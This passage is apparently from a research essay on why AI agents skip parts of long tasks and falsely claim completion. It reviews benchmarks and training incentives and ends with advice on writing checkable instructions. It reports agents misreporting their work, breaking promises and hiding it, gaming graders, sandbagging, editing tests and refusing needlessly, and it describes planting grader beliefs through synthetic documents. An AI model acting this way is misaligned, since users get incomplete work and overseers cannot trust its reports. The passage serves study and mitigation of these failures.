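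Neither study reports coverage. Pu and colleagues scored success and intermediate checkpoints, but an agent can miss a checkpoint either by skipping a step or by doing it on the wrong file. Huang and colleagues checked required steps but combined them with the final result in one score. They also cut runs off after five minutes, so their tasks are much shorter than a review of 120 contracts. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies the wording even more finely, with 32 versions of each of 69 families of server-administration tasks, but it looks at whether agents act on the wrong target, do too much or fail to act. All this work supports the view that imprecise instructions lead to worse results, but it is still unknown how often those results came from skipping part of the work.

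### When the instruction was exact

Agents often skip steps even when the user spells them out, which suggests that imprecision is not the main cause. In *AgentIF* (2025), a benchmark of 707 instructions from 50 kinds of agent task, models generally followed the stated constraints poorly, especially complicated ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand the general task but miss exceptions and prohibitions written in the prompt, then carry the error through a long series of commands.

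*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), which introduced BS-Bench, compares how often agents promise to follow a procedure with how often they follow it. Shin calls the difference the compliance gap. The paper's central example is an instruction to open each file individually with a reading tool, without using scripts or other agents. In the main experiment, the agent had 50 files to check and could also use a batch tool that handled them all in one call. Shin recorded whether the agent agreed to follow the procedure and used the log of tool calls to calculate the share of files it had read individually.

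Six models did this ten times with each of four prompts, a default and three variations on it. The table shows the percentage of files they read individually with each variation.

| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 |
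| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 |

In the default condition, no model read any file individually in any of the 60 sessions, although the models agreed to the procedure at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions but did not follow it in any of them.

However, the default instruction may not have been exact. Shin describes it only as "check these files" and doesn't print the full prompts. If those words were the whole instruction, a batch call would be a reasonable way to follow it, and the zeros would be evidence of underspecification rather than disobedience. The models' replies, which included promises to read each file individually, suggest that they had received the more exact wording somewhere, but Shin doesn't confirm this.

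When the prompt explicitly ruled out batch reading, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually. GPT-4o still read none individually, and Llama read 10%.

In the deadline column, models read about 75% of the files individually on average, slightly more than when Shin prohibited batch reading. This is odd, because if models use the batch tool to save effort, a deadline should make them use it more. Perhaps any added emphasis makes a model take the request more seriously. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that precision made the difference in the other columns.

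### What the models did without the shortcut

In a further 120 sessions, Shin removed the tools that let the agent delegate the reading. The share of files read individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini read 100% of the files individually, but Llama read only 24%. In a separate test, a single mid-session correction fixed all 30 runs.

Inability therefore can't explain the zeros for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini. But removing the tools may not have made the models more obedient. Without the batch tool, reading the files one by one was the only practical way to do the task, so an agent that ignored the instruction would have done the same.

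Compliance also depended on the kind of procedure. Averaged over the six models, it was 0% for reading files individually, 20% for comparing three sources one at a time, 63% for reporting on each file before opening the next, and 97% for recording a reason for every decision. It was 4% for a task in which the agent had to find and mask personal data before starting the analysis. That task had no batch tool, so the temptation of a shortcut can't fully explain the low compliance.

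Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards the text a model writes but not the steps behind it. That would fit, since a recorded reason is text the user can see and a masking step usually isn't. But the averages hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 complied fully with the source comparison, while three of the other five models didn't comply at all. A general account of training doesn't explain why models trained in broadly similar ways differ so much.

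### Whether the text alone can reveal the gap

Shin also asked ten volunteers without special expertise to classify 29 pairs of sessions as genuine, partial or false compliance from the text alone. One had seen information about the tool calls, so Shin excluded that person from the main result. The other nine barely agreed (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The agent had followed the procedure in 15 of the cases, but the majority of the raters didn't recognise any of them.

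All 15 agents had worked honestly, but the raters didn't recognise this in any of them. Random guessing among three labels would have got about five right, so a score of zero suggests that the raters were leaning towards one of the wrong answers, perhaps because they had become suspicious of everything. Language models that judged the same sessions got between 40% and 53% right on average, and 60% at best. Shin calls those results preliminary, but they are better than chance, which suggests that the text contained some information about what the agents had done.

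Shin nevertheless argues that no reader, human or machine, could ever detect the gap from text alone, and offers a proof. Let *Y* be the text and *B* the agent's behaviour, such as the share of files it read individually. The best prediction of the behaviour from the text is E[*B* | *Y*], and the part that this prediction misses is

*D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*].

The proof starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which implies that no analysis of a text can contain more information about the behaviour than the text itself. Shin then assumes that *D* is statistically independent of *Y* and concludes that no judgement based on the text carries any information about *D*.

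The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. *D* was defined as the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict, and the proof doesn't limit how much the text does predict. In OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 once told the user that it had left 113 proofs unread, so the user could tell that the review was incomplete without seeing the tool calls. Such cases also cast doubt on the assumption of independence, because the size of the likely error depends on the text. An honest admission leaves much less uncertainty about what the agent did than "all files reviewed" does.

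Suppose 100 runs end with the same sentence, "I read all 50 files individually", and it is true of 30 of them. A reader can learn from experience that such reports are true 30% of the time, but can't tell from the sentence which 30 to believe. The log of tool calls can show in which runs the agent read each file individually.

BS-Bench needs replication before anyone relies on its numbers. Shin is the sole author, the raters weren't experts, and the models are considerably older than those in OverclaimBench. Its claim that no earlier benchmark had measured whether agents follow a procedure is also doubtful, because *OctoBench* (2026) came out a few months before. OctoBench records everything a coding agent does and uses a judge model to check the record against a list of rules, so it can detect violations even when the final result looks correct.

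### How much precision explains

Precise wording most clearly affects which job the agent does. If the company names its five points, the agent is much more likely to check them in the contracts it opens. If it doesn't, the agent has to guess what to check. Precise wording also affects how the agent works, but less reliably. An outright ban on batch reading changed the behaviour of four models and had little or no effect on two others.

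The evidence is weakest on whether precise instructions make an agent finish all of the work. The closest thing to a test is a comparison in OverclaimBench, where Opus 5 had less than half as many incomplete runs when the prompt told it to do all of the work itself. The comparison did not use random assignment, so it can't establish that the wording caused the whole drop.

Vague wording explains even less about false reports, since it gives an agent no reason to report 120 contracts after opening 90.

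A better estimate would require randomly assigning agents vague or exact instructions for the same long review and counting what they open. None of these studies ran this experiment. For now, it seems reasonable to treat imprecision as one substantial cause of skipped work and to expect some skipping even when the instruction is exact.

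## Why training and long tasks favour stopping early

Agents skip work even when the instruction is exact, so vague wording can't be the only cause. Reinforcement learning is probably another. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm reinforces the behaviour in attempts that scored well. If the grading doesn't detect skipped work, training may reward skipping. Long tasks add other pressures to stop early. But in one well-documented episode, users complained of laziness after the developer had changed only the software and settings around the model.

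### How one score per run can reward a false report

Suppose a developer trains an agent on jobs like reviewing 120 supplier contracts. The model attempts the same review several times, and a grader gives each attempt a single score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

The score applies to the whole run. If the agent opens 90 contracts, stops, writes that it reviewed all 120 and gets a pass, training reinforces the 90 readings, the early stop and the false sentence. Over many attempts, the algorithm can separate useful actions from useless ones, but only by their effect on the score. If the grader reads only the report, opening the last 30 contracts has little effect on the score unless one of them contains a problem that the grader knows about. If the developer also penalises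 long runs, opening them may lower the score. Training can therefore reinforce stopping early and claiming to have finished, even if the model never plans to deceive anyone.

A small model shows how these incentives add up. Its numbers are only an illustration. A run that passes earns 1 and a run that fails earns 0. Doing the whole job costs 0.2, and doing a share *s* of it costs 0.2*s*. This cost stands for anything that makes extra work unattractive in training, such as a penalty on long runs. The grader normally passes any report that claims a complete review, but in 10% of runs it also checks one random item and fails the run if the agent skipped it. An agent that does a share *s* of the work and claims to have done everything therefore earns, on average,

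1 − 0.1(1 − *s*) − 0.2*s* = 0.9 − 0.1*s*.

An agent that does all the work earns an average reward of 0.8, while one that does nothing and claims success earns 0.9. With a checking rate *q* and an effort penalty *c*, an agent that does a share *s* of the work earns (1 − *q*) + (*q* − *c*)*s* on average, so skipping work raises the average reward whenever *q* is below *c*. Checking ten items instead of one in the same 10% of runs would catch more agents that skip a little, but an agent that did nothing would still earn 0.9.

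Real agents usually do a good part of the job. One reason may be that some items take more effort than others. Suppose the effort of reading the 90 shortest contracts takes 0.05 off the agent's score, and reading the 30 longest takes off the other 0.15. An agent that reads only the short ones and claims to have read them all scores 1 − 0.025 − 0.05 = 0.925, which beats both doing everything and doing nothing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has observed that agents mostly skip the harder parts, which would fit this explanation. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded them for leaving out parts where they might fail visibly, and for not mentioning the omission.

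Now suppose the grader deducts 0.3 from any report that discloses a gap and applies no other penalty for the gap. An agent that does half the work earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 if it says so and 0.85 if it hides this. The two reports would earn the same only if the deduction fell to 0.05.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often graders really check the work or how much effort each step takes, and both surely vary between tasks. But graders can probably check less often where checking is harder, so the model predicts more skipping on that work, which is where Greenblatt sees it most.

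### Rewarding honest admissions

If the grader simply stopped penalising agents for admitting a gap, an agent that did nothing and said so would score 1, more than the 0.8 for doing the whole job. The grader has to score doing nothing lower than doing the job, and lying lower still.

Suppose it deducts *d* times the share of the work that the agent admits leaving undone, and deducts *F* (1 in the example above) when it catches a false claim. Doing the work beats admitting a gap if *d* is greater than *c*, and admitting the gap beats hiding it if *qF* is greater than *d*. With a checking rate of 10% and an effort cost of 0.2, *F* must be more than 2, so a run with a detected false claim must score below −1. If *d* is 0.25 and *F* is 3, an agent earns 0.8 for doing everything, 0.775 for doing half and saying so, and 0.75 for doing half and hiding it.

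OpenAI tried a narrower remedy with GPT-5. According to the model's August 2025 system card, OpenAI trained it on tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI reported deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses on conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor o3.

Rewarding admissions only when the work is impossible avoids rewarding an agent for being idle. But it leaves the incentives on feasible work unchanged, so it helps there only if the honesty carries over. Later results suggest it doesn't carry over reliably. In OverclaimBench, where every task was feasible, the GPT-5.6 models rarely admitted the gaps in their work. But OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.6 differently, so this isn't a test of the GPT-5 method.

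### Whether models learn to follow the grader

In the small model, the algorithm favours skipping steps regardless of what goes on inside the agent. Training might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It defines the term as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

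Optimising for a grader's approval is hard to measure, because it produces the same behaviour as trying to help the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. So the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader by training them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described an OpenAI grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers did not simply put these claims in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

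The documents had to cover the leadership as well as the grader because, in preliminary trials where they described only one party, models sometimes inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might then have done so to serve its developers.

Both copies then took a coding test in which the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish the task. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) from the reinforcement learning that produced o3. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time.

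The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Its behaviour did change when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It may have assumed all along that graders reward completion, though the study doesn't establish this. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient in general.

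A transcript selected as an example shows the model's reasoning. The model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and that an honest refusal would fail them. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on choices with no moral content, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a list in Python. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preference influenced the model's choices more at the late checkpoint than at the early one. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the balance between them changed comparatively little, so the late checkpoint hadn't simply become more responsive to everything it read. They also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that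 had learned to cheat by editing test files when Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks. On the list-writing choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives further evidence from the same part of o3's training. The model reasoned more and more about how a task was rewarded, graded or monitored, and searched its environment for a grader more often, even though the rate of observed successful reward hacking in training stayed very low. Apparently a model can learn to think about graders without often managing to cheat them, although skipping an item without saying so might not have counted as a hack.

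Both studies used o3 checkpoints that had received no safety training, not the o3 that the public used. The trend in reward-seeking comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In the promise experiment, the model broke its promise in order to finish the job, so the result isn't evidence about skipped work. A reward-seeking agent might be more thorough than other agents if it believed that the grader would check every contract. It would skip contracts only if it expected a shallow check. Fu describes coding agents that reason this way, but he doesn't say how often they do.

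Safety training changed o3's behaviour unevenly. In a test that pressures an agent to falsify a log, OpenAI saw misbehaviour fall from 95.2% at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model. In another, where a high score would have unwelcome consequences for the model, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a third, which tests whether an agent falsely claims to have completed an impossible coding task, the share of runs with reasoning about grading or oversight barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. Such reasoning nearly vanished from the log test, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had become honest for the right reasons or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

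### The pressure to be concise

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep runs short. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and each one costs money. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human reviewers used to favour longer answers, which taught models to write at length. He said developers then pushed models towards brevity, and that if they push too far, models quietly do less than the user asked. Yoshua Bengio likewise told her that companies train models to solve problems without using too much compute, though neither man supplied data in the article.

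In the Claude Code sessions that Stella Laurenzo audited, her team used a stop hook, a script that the harness runs when an agent tries to finish. According to TechRadar, stop-hook violations rose from zero in early March 2026 to around ten a day. These were cases where the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission.

In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced users' complaints to three changes in the product.

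| Change | In force (2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster responses, but users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final response | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

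The word limit can't have caused the laziness that Laurenzo found, although Nolan's article mentions an attempt to make the model more concise as one of the causes. Laurenzo published her audit before the limit took effect. An earlier article in Fortune (2026), from 14 April, describes complaints about inappropriate shortcuts and connects them to the lower default for reasoning, which fits the timing of the audit much better. Lowering the default was also a kind of economy measure. Anthropic did it mainly to reduce waiting times, but noted that it helped users stay within their usage limits.

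The lower default may not explain the whole decline either. Laurenzo linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that this change affected only the display. In another thread, he reported on five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. The model produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected the cause was a feature that lets the model decide how much to think on each turn. Anthropic's later account doesn't list this feature among its three causes.

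Laurenzo's figures come from one company's sessions, and several things changed in the same weeks, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the changes did not alter the model's weights, so the episode does show that an agent can get worse without further training. The bug also suggests how an agent could leave work undone by accident. The agent might set aside 30 long contracts for later, lose the reasoning in which it decided this, and then write its report as if it had finished.

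A word limit alone shouldn't stop an agent from saying what it skipped, since "30 contracts not read" fits easily into 100 words. Anthropic measured how the limit affected coding quality but doesn't report whether it made agents less likely to disclose unfinished work.

### Nearly full context windows

A long run can fill the context window. Many harnesses then compact the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. If a harness used in training did this badly or not at all, a run that reached the limit would fail however good the work was, and agents would learn to stop before reaching it.

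Greenblatt suspects something like this in Claude Opus 4.5, which often declared a job finished just before it ran out of its 200,000-token window. Opus 4.6 has a million-token window, and he attributes most of its improvement to the extra room. However, it still tended to begin stopping early at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. A model that was only trying to finish before its window filled would be expected to stop later. Perhaps the amount of work already done matters more than the space left, or the model learned to stop early in training runs with less room. His estimates are rough, and his tasks changed at about the time he switched models.

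Experimenters could tell these explanations apart by filling part of the context window with irrelevant text before the job starts. If the agent then opens fewer contracts, space is the problem. If it opens the same number, it is probably responding to how much work it has done.

### Stated budgets

Greenblatt found that agents use a budget as an excuse to stop, and recommends setting it higher than one would otherwise want. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, some of the agents responsible cited "time constraints" that nobody had set. He therefore avoids any wording that implies hurry.

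The deadline result in BS-Bench is some reason to doubt that mentioning time always does harm. But those sessions covered only 50 files, whereas Greenblatt's agents made the excuse after doing a lot of work. A budget also has legitimate uses, and an agent that stops at its limit and lists what remains has followed the instruction.

### Training on short runs

If developers train a model mostly on short jobs, they may never notice a tendency to stop early that ruins many long ones. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of stopping early at each step. It will complete about 98% of 20-step jobs, so training on those does little to correct the tendency. On the contract review, which has 600 checks at one step each, it will reach the end only about 55% of the time.

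Training on short jobs can also teach an agent the wrong signs of completion. Fu cites an account in which agents tend to stop at the first sign of progress, such as a passing test or an applied patch, even if the job involves many files. On a small programming task, a passing test often means the work is done, so training on such tasks could plausibly produce this habit. A proper test would compare models that differ only in the length of their training runs.

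### Gaming, a wrongly learned goal, or inability

An agent may stop early because it is trying to satisfy a grader, because it learned a poor substitute for finishing the job, or because it can't do the rest. These explanations need different remedies, but a single transcript is often consistent with all three.

Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known example of an agent learning the wrong goal. Researchers trained the agent to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so training did not distinguish collecting it from running to the right, and the agent learned to run to the right. A model that writes reports might similarly learn to produce text that looks like a complete review, if its training never distinguished reports on finished work from equally convincing reports on unfinished work. It could then write "all 120 reviewed" without thinking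 about a grader.

One of Greenblatt's cases shows how hard it is to tell. He asked Opus 4.5 to make some code asynchronous, so that the program could do other work while it waited. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. The agent presented this as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. When told explicitly to remove the old versions, it removed only some of them and again didn't mention what was left.

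A model might do this to keep the tests passing, either because it was gaming a grader or because it had learned that changing tests is bad and passing them is good. Greenblatt thinks that training may have punished the model for altering tests or making them fail. The code was also hard to test, so the agent may have doubted that it could make the conversion work. When Greenblatt asked whether it had carried out the conversion, it said that it hadn't. It was therefore able to recognise the gap, but its answer doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

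The promise experiment is the best evidence for gaming, because a habit shouldn't depend so heavily on what the model believes about its grader. In ordinary use, though, skipping looks more like habit than gaming, because agents rarely mention graders. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of its internal Codex traffic, and Greenblatt's agents typically skipped work without giving any reason.

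But models may also take graders into account without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is evidence that the representation affected behaviour in training, but it doesn't show that the same thing makes an agent skip contracts when working for a customer.

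Inability is the easiest of the three explanations to test. It probably explains why agents skip some hard items, but not why they report those items as done. Greenblatt favours a mixture. He suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks has taught models a loose collection of habits that make work look successful, along with some motivated reasoning. He doubts that current models are deliberately sabotaging anything. His account seems the most likely one for released models, though it is flexible enough to fit almost any transcript.

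Experiments could do better than transcripts, because the accounts predict different results.

| Experiment | If the agent is gaming the score | If it learned the wrong goal | If it is unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only its belief about what the grader checks | Coverage changes | Little change | Little change |
| Give it a skipped item on its own | It succeeds | It succeeds | It fails |
| Train it with frequent checks, then test it where it believes nobody checks | Skipping returns | The improvement lasts | Little improvement at any point |

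The results would be less clear-cut than the predictions. An agent might be able to handle any single contract but lose track when given 120, so the experimenter should also test it with an external checklist that records which ones remain. Training with frequent checks might also turn one kind of agent into another, by teaching a model with a harmless habit to pay attention to when graders are checking its work.

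Højmark and colleagues' method would suit the experiment on beliefs. One copy of a model would learn from documents that graders check every file, and the other would learn that graders read only the final report. The experimenter would then give both copies the same long review and count the files each opened. The researchers warn that models recall planted beliefs less reliably in complex settings, so if both copies opened the same number of files, it might only mean that they hadn't recalled what they learned about the graders.

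## Writing the task so that missing work can be seen

Users can write a task so that skipped work is visible in the results. For example, they can ask an agent reviewing contracts for an entry on every contract, so that anyone can count the entries and see whether any are missing. A list of problems doesn't show how many contracts the agent read.

### Seven decisions to make before the agent starts

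1. Name the unit of work. Here it is one contract together with its amendments, which may be in separate files. Otherwise an agent can open 120 files and still miss the amendment that changed a price.
2. Fix the list of units and count it. The user or a simple program should make this list, because an agent that overlooks a contract while making the list won't report it as missing later.
3. Say what the agent must do to each unit. For the contracts, this means naming the five points and saying what counts as a problem under each.
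4. Require evidence for each result, such as a clause number and the first few words of the clause.
5. Define "done", "not applicable" and "blocked". A check is done when the agent has recorded what the contract provides, or that it contains no such term. "Not applicable" means that the question doesn't arise, as with the renewal date of a one-off purchase. "Blocked" means that the agent tried and couldn't do the check.
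6. Say which shortcuts are allowed. Text search is a good way to find a clause in a contract but a poor way to decide which contracts to open.
7. Require a list of what the agent did not do, even if the list turns out to be empty.

Good evidence supports some of this advice. Models complied more often when Yang, Shi and colleagues stated a requirement, and most models complied when Shin explicitly ruled out batch reading.

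The evidence for fixing the list in advance is less direct. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can detect what is missing from a text. They did poorly even on texts of about 5,000 tokens, and worse when less was missing. An agent that has dropped three of 120 contracts faces a similar task when it checks its work. Newer models may be better at this, but a file listing makes it possible to find the missing contracts without relying on that ability.

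A definition of "done" can also matter a great deal. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), agents working through procurement plans often repeated a finished step when the user mentioned it again. The researchers then added a rule to do each step once and only confirm it if it came up later. Out of 32 projects, the number DeepSeek V4 Pro completed flawlessly rose from 16 to 32 with reasoning on, but only from 4 to 11 with reasoning off.

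Naming the unit, asking for clause references and requiring a list of undone work are habits from auditing and clerical work. They take little effort and seem sensible, but these experiments didn't test them.

### The contract instruction, rewritten

Following these steps, the purchasing department might write:

> Review the 120 supplier contracts listed in contracts.csv, treating a contract and its amendments as one contract. Read each contract in full and fill in its row in review.csv before you open the next one. The columns are renewal date, notice period, price-increase clause, cap on liability and data-protection terms. In each cell, write what the contract provides, the clause number and the first eight words of the clause. Start the cell with FLAG if the contract renews within 90 days, needs more than six months' notice, allows price increases without a limit, has no cap on liability,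 or lets the supplier handle personal data without data-protection terms. If the contract lacks the term, write ABSENT and name the sections you read. If a column doesn't apply to the contract, write NOT APPLICABLE and the reason. If you can't do the check, write BLOCKED and what you tried, then continue. Leave a cell empty if you haven't done the check. You may search a contract for a clause, and you may give batches of ten contracts to subagents. Do not review only a sample, and do not copy findings from one contract to another. The job is complete when no cell is empty. In your report, state how many rows are complete and list every contract with an empty or blocked cell.

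The result is a table with 120 rows and five columns, or 600 cells. Four of the rows might look like this, leaving out the quoted words to save space:

| Contract | Renewal date | Notice period | Price-increase clause | Cap on liability | Data-protection terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 014 | 1 March 2027 (3.1) | 90 days (3.2) | FLAG: no limit (6.4) | €1 million (11.2) | Standard terms (14) |
| 058 | NOT APPLICABLE: one-off purchase | NOT APPLICABLE: one-off purchase | NOT APPLICABLE: one-off purchase | FLAG: ABSENT, read sections 1–9 | NOT APPLICABLE: no personal data |
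| 097 | | | | | |
| 103 | BLOCKED: scan unreadable | BLOCKED: scan unreadable | BLOCKED: scan unreadable | BLOCKED: scan unreadable | BLOCKED: scan unreadable |

If the agent opens only 90 contracts and follows the instruction, 30 rows stay empty, and a spreadsheet can count the 150 empty cells immediately. If it reads every contract but never checks the liability cap, that column stays empty. The user can also rerun the task on just the empty rows.

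### What a filled cell can hide

An agent can still hide skipped work by filling the cell, most easily with "absent" or "not applicable", because neither answer requires citing a clause. The instruction therefore requires a reason, and the user should also check how often each answer occurs. If almost all of the company's contracts have a notice period, 30 rows without one are suspicious. An agent could also overuse "blocked", but the user can usually detect this by opening a few of the blocked files.

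Invented clauses are easier to catch, because a program can search each contract for the quoted words and list the quotations it doesn't find. But this search won't catch a real quotation from a clause that a later amendment replaced. An agent that finds clauses by keyword and never reads the amendments can fill the whole table with real quotations. The user still needs the transcript to see how much of each contract the agent opened.

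Some gaps won't appear in the table. Somebody may have saved a contract in the wrong folder, so it isn't among the 120. A contract may also have a problem outside the five points, such as a missing signature.

### When the agent should ask instead of guessing

Even a careful instruction leaves some things open. Suppose the agent's best guess has a probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong guess costs *L*, and a question costs *c*. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

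*pL* > *c*.

An agent may be 80% sure that "finalize the email" means saving it as a draft rather than sending it. If a wrong guess would take 100 minutes to repair, guessing will waste 20 minutes on average, so the agent should ask if the question takes only two minutes. If it is equally unsure about a date format that takes a minute to change, it should pick one and say which. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a similar rule: the agent asks only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve what it does next.

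If the agent asks a question while the user is away, it may wait all night for an answer, so it makes sense to have it ask everything it can before it starts. If it is unsure about a contract later, it can mark the cell as blocked, write down the question, and continue with the next contract.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents decide between acting and asking. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces and services. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but a small change in the other should make it refuse or ask. In one pair, the clear version tells the agent to revise an email and save it as a draft without sending it. The other version tells it to "finalize" the draft, which could mean saving or sending. "Clean up my Gmail" is also ambiguous, since it could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. In a purchasing department, "reconcile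 the invoices" could mean listing the mismatches or changing the records.

An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. On the 30 pairs with ambiguous actions, the 17 models passed about 39% on average, and the best passed 53.3%. Other pairs covered other reasons to stop, such as missing details and broken tools. Across all pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%.

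These two models scored nearly the same but tended to make opposite mistakes. Gemini handled 90.5% of the clear tasks correctly but stopped properly on only 65.4% of the others. For Opus, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. The published statistics imply that Gemini needlessly refused or asked a question on roughly 6% of the clear tasks, and Opus on roughly 19%.

### What questions gain and cost

Liu and colleagues also tried a strict instruction to check that the request is clear and achievable before acting, and to refuse or ask if it isn't. Gemini 3 Flash went from passing 40.1% of the pairs to 62.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 36.9% to 58.2%. But the instruction also caused more needless stopping. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of needless stops on clear tasks rose from 5.4% to 11.5%, and Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, became too cautious. The researchers knew what kinds of problems the benchmark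 contained when they wrote the instruction, so an ordinary user's version would probably help less.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, had less success with prompting than Liu and colleagues. Their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. The tasks were different, since these models answered questions about tables and texts, but the scoring may matter more. Liu and colleagues counted whether the agent stopped and asked, not whether the answer would have helped it.

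Training may be a better way to get the balance right. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one benchmark. It decided correctly whether to ask on about 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Some other methods asked about as often but were much less accurate at judging when a question was necessary, so a high rate of questions isn't a good sign by itself.

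Questions also help more with some gaps than with others. Huang and colleagues estimated that if the agents in AM-Bench had received the information they asked for, they would have improved mainly at completing the task and only a little at keeping to constraints. This is probably because an agent has no reason to ask about a restriction it doesn't know exists. If the purchasing department objects to sampling, it should say so in the instruction rather than rely on the agent to ask.

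The estimates also suggest that it is better to leave a goal out than to describe it vaguely. Without answers, agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but with answers, they would have succeeded an estimated 5 points more often. This fits the suggestion by Pu and colleagues that agents notice a gap more easily than a misleading phrase. However, nobody gave the agents the answers and reran the tasks to check the estimates.

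A separate program can also decide when to ask. She and colleagues built one that checks each tool call before it runs and requests confirmation if it can't trace the choice to the user's request or to earlier results. They compared it with a judge model that had no such procedure. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the program interrupted 13.0% of successful runs and the judge interrupted 31.2%. The program was wrong about 18.7% of the misaligned runs and the judge about 32.4%.

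### Splitting the work

OverclaimBench provides the best evidence for splitting up a document review. Agents that had to delegate read more and found more of the planted defects. The contract review would divide easily into twelve batches of ten, with a fresh agent filling in the same five columns for each batch. A program could then join the twelve tables and count the 600 cells, so nobody would have to trust a main agent's summary of what the others did.

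A single agent may also do better with explicit stages. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) reports that adding a plan divided into stages raised an agent's success rate on simulated household tasks to 92% and cut its average run from about 22 steps to 16. Giving the agent complete records of earlier successful runs worked worse than giving it no memory, perhaps because much of each record was irrelevant to the agent's current stage.

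Splitting contracts between agents can lead them to judge the same clause differently, though exact thresholds help with this. An agent will also miss a contradiction between a supplier's two contracts if it sees only one of them, so it helps to sort the contracts by supplier before dividing them.

### Keeping the list outside the model's memory

An agent that has read 70 long contracts may lose track of which ones remain. The harness can instead keep a list of them in a file or database, which remains available when the context window fills up. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. In 36 tasks, agents had to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items of a certain kind in a code repository, and a program checked each item they submitted.

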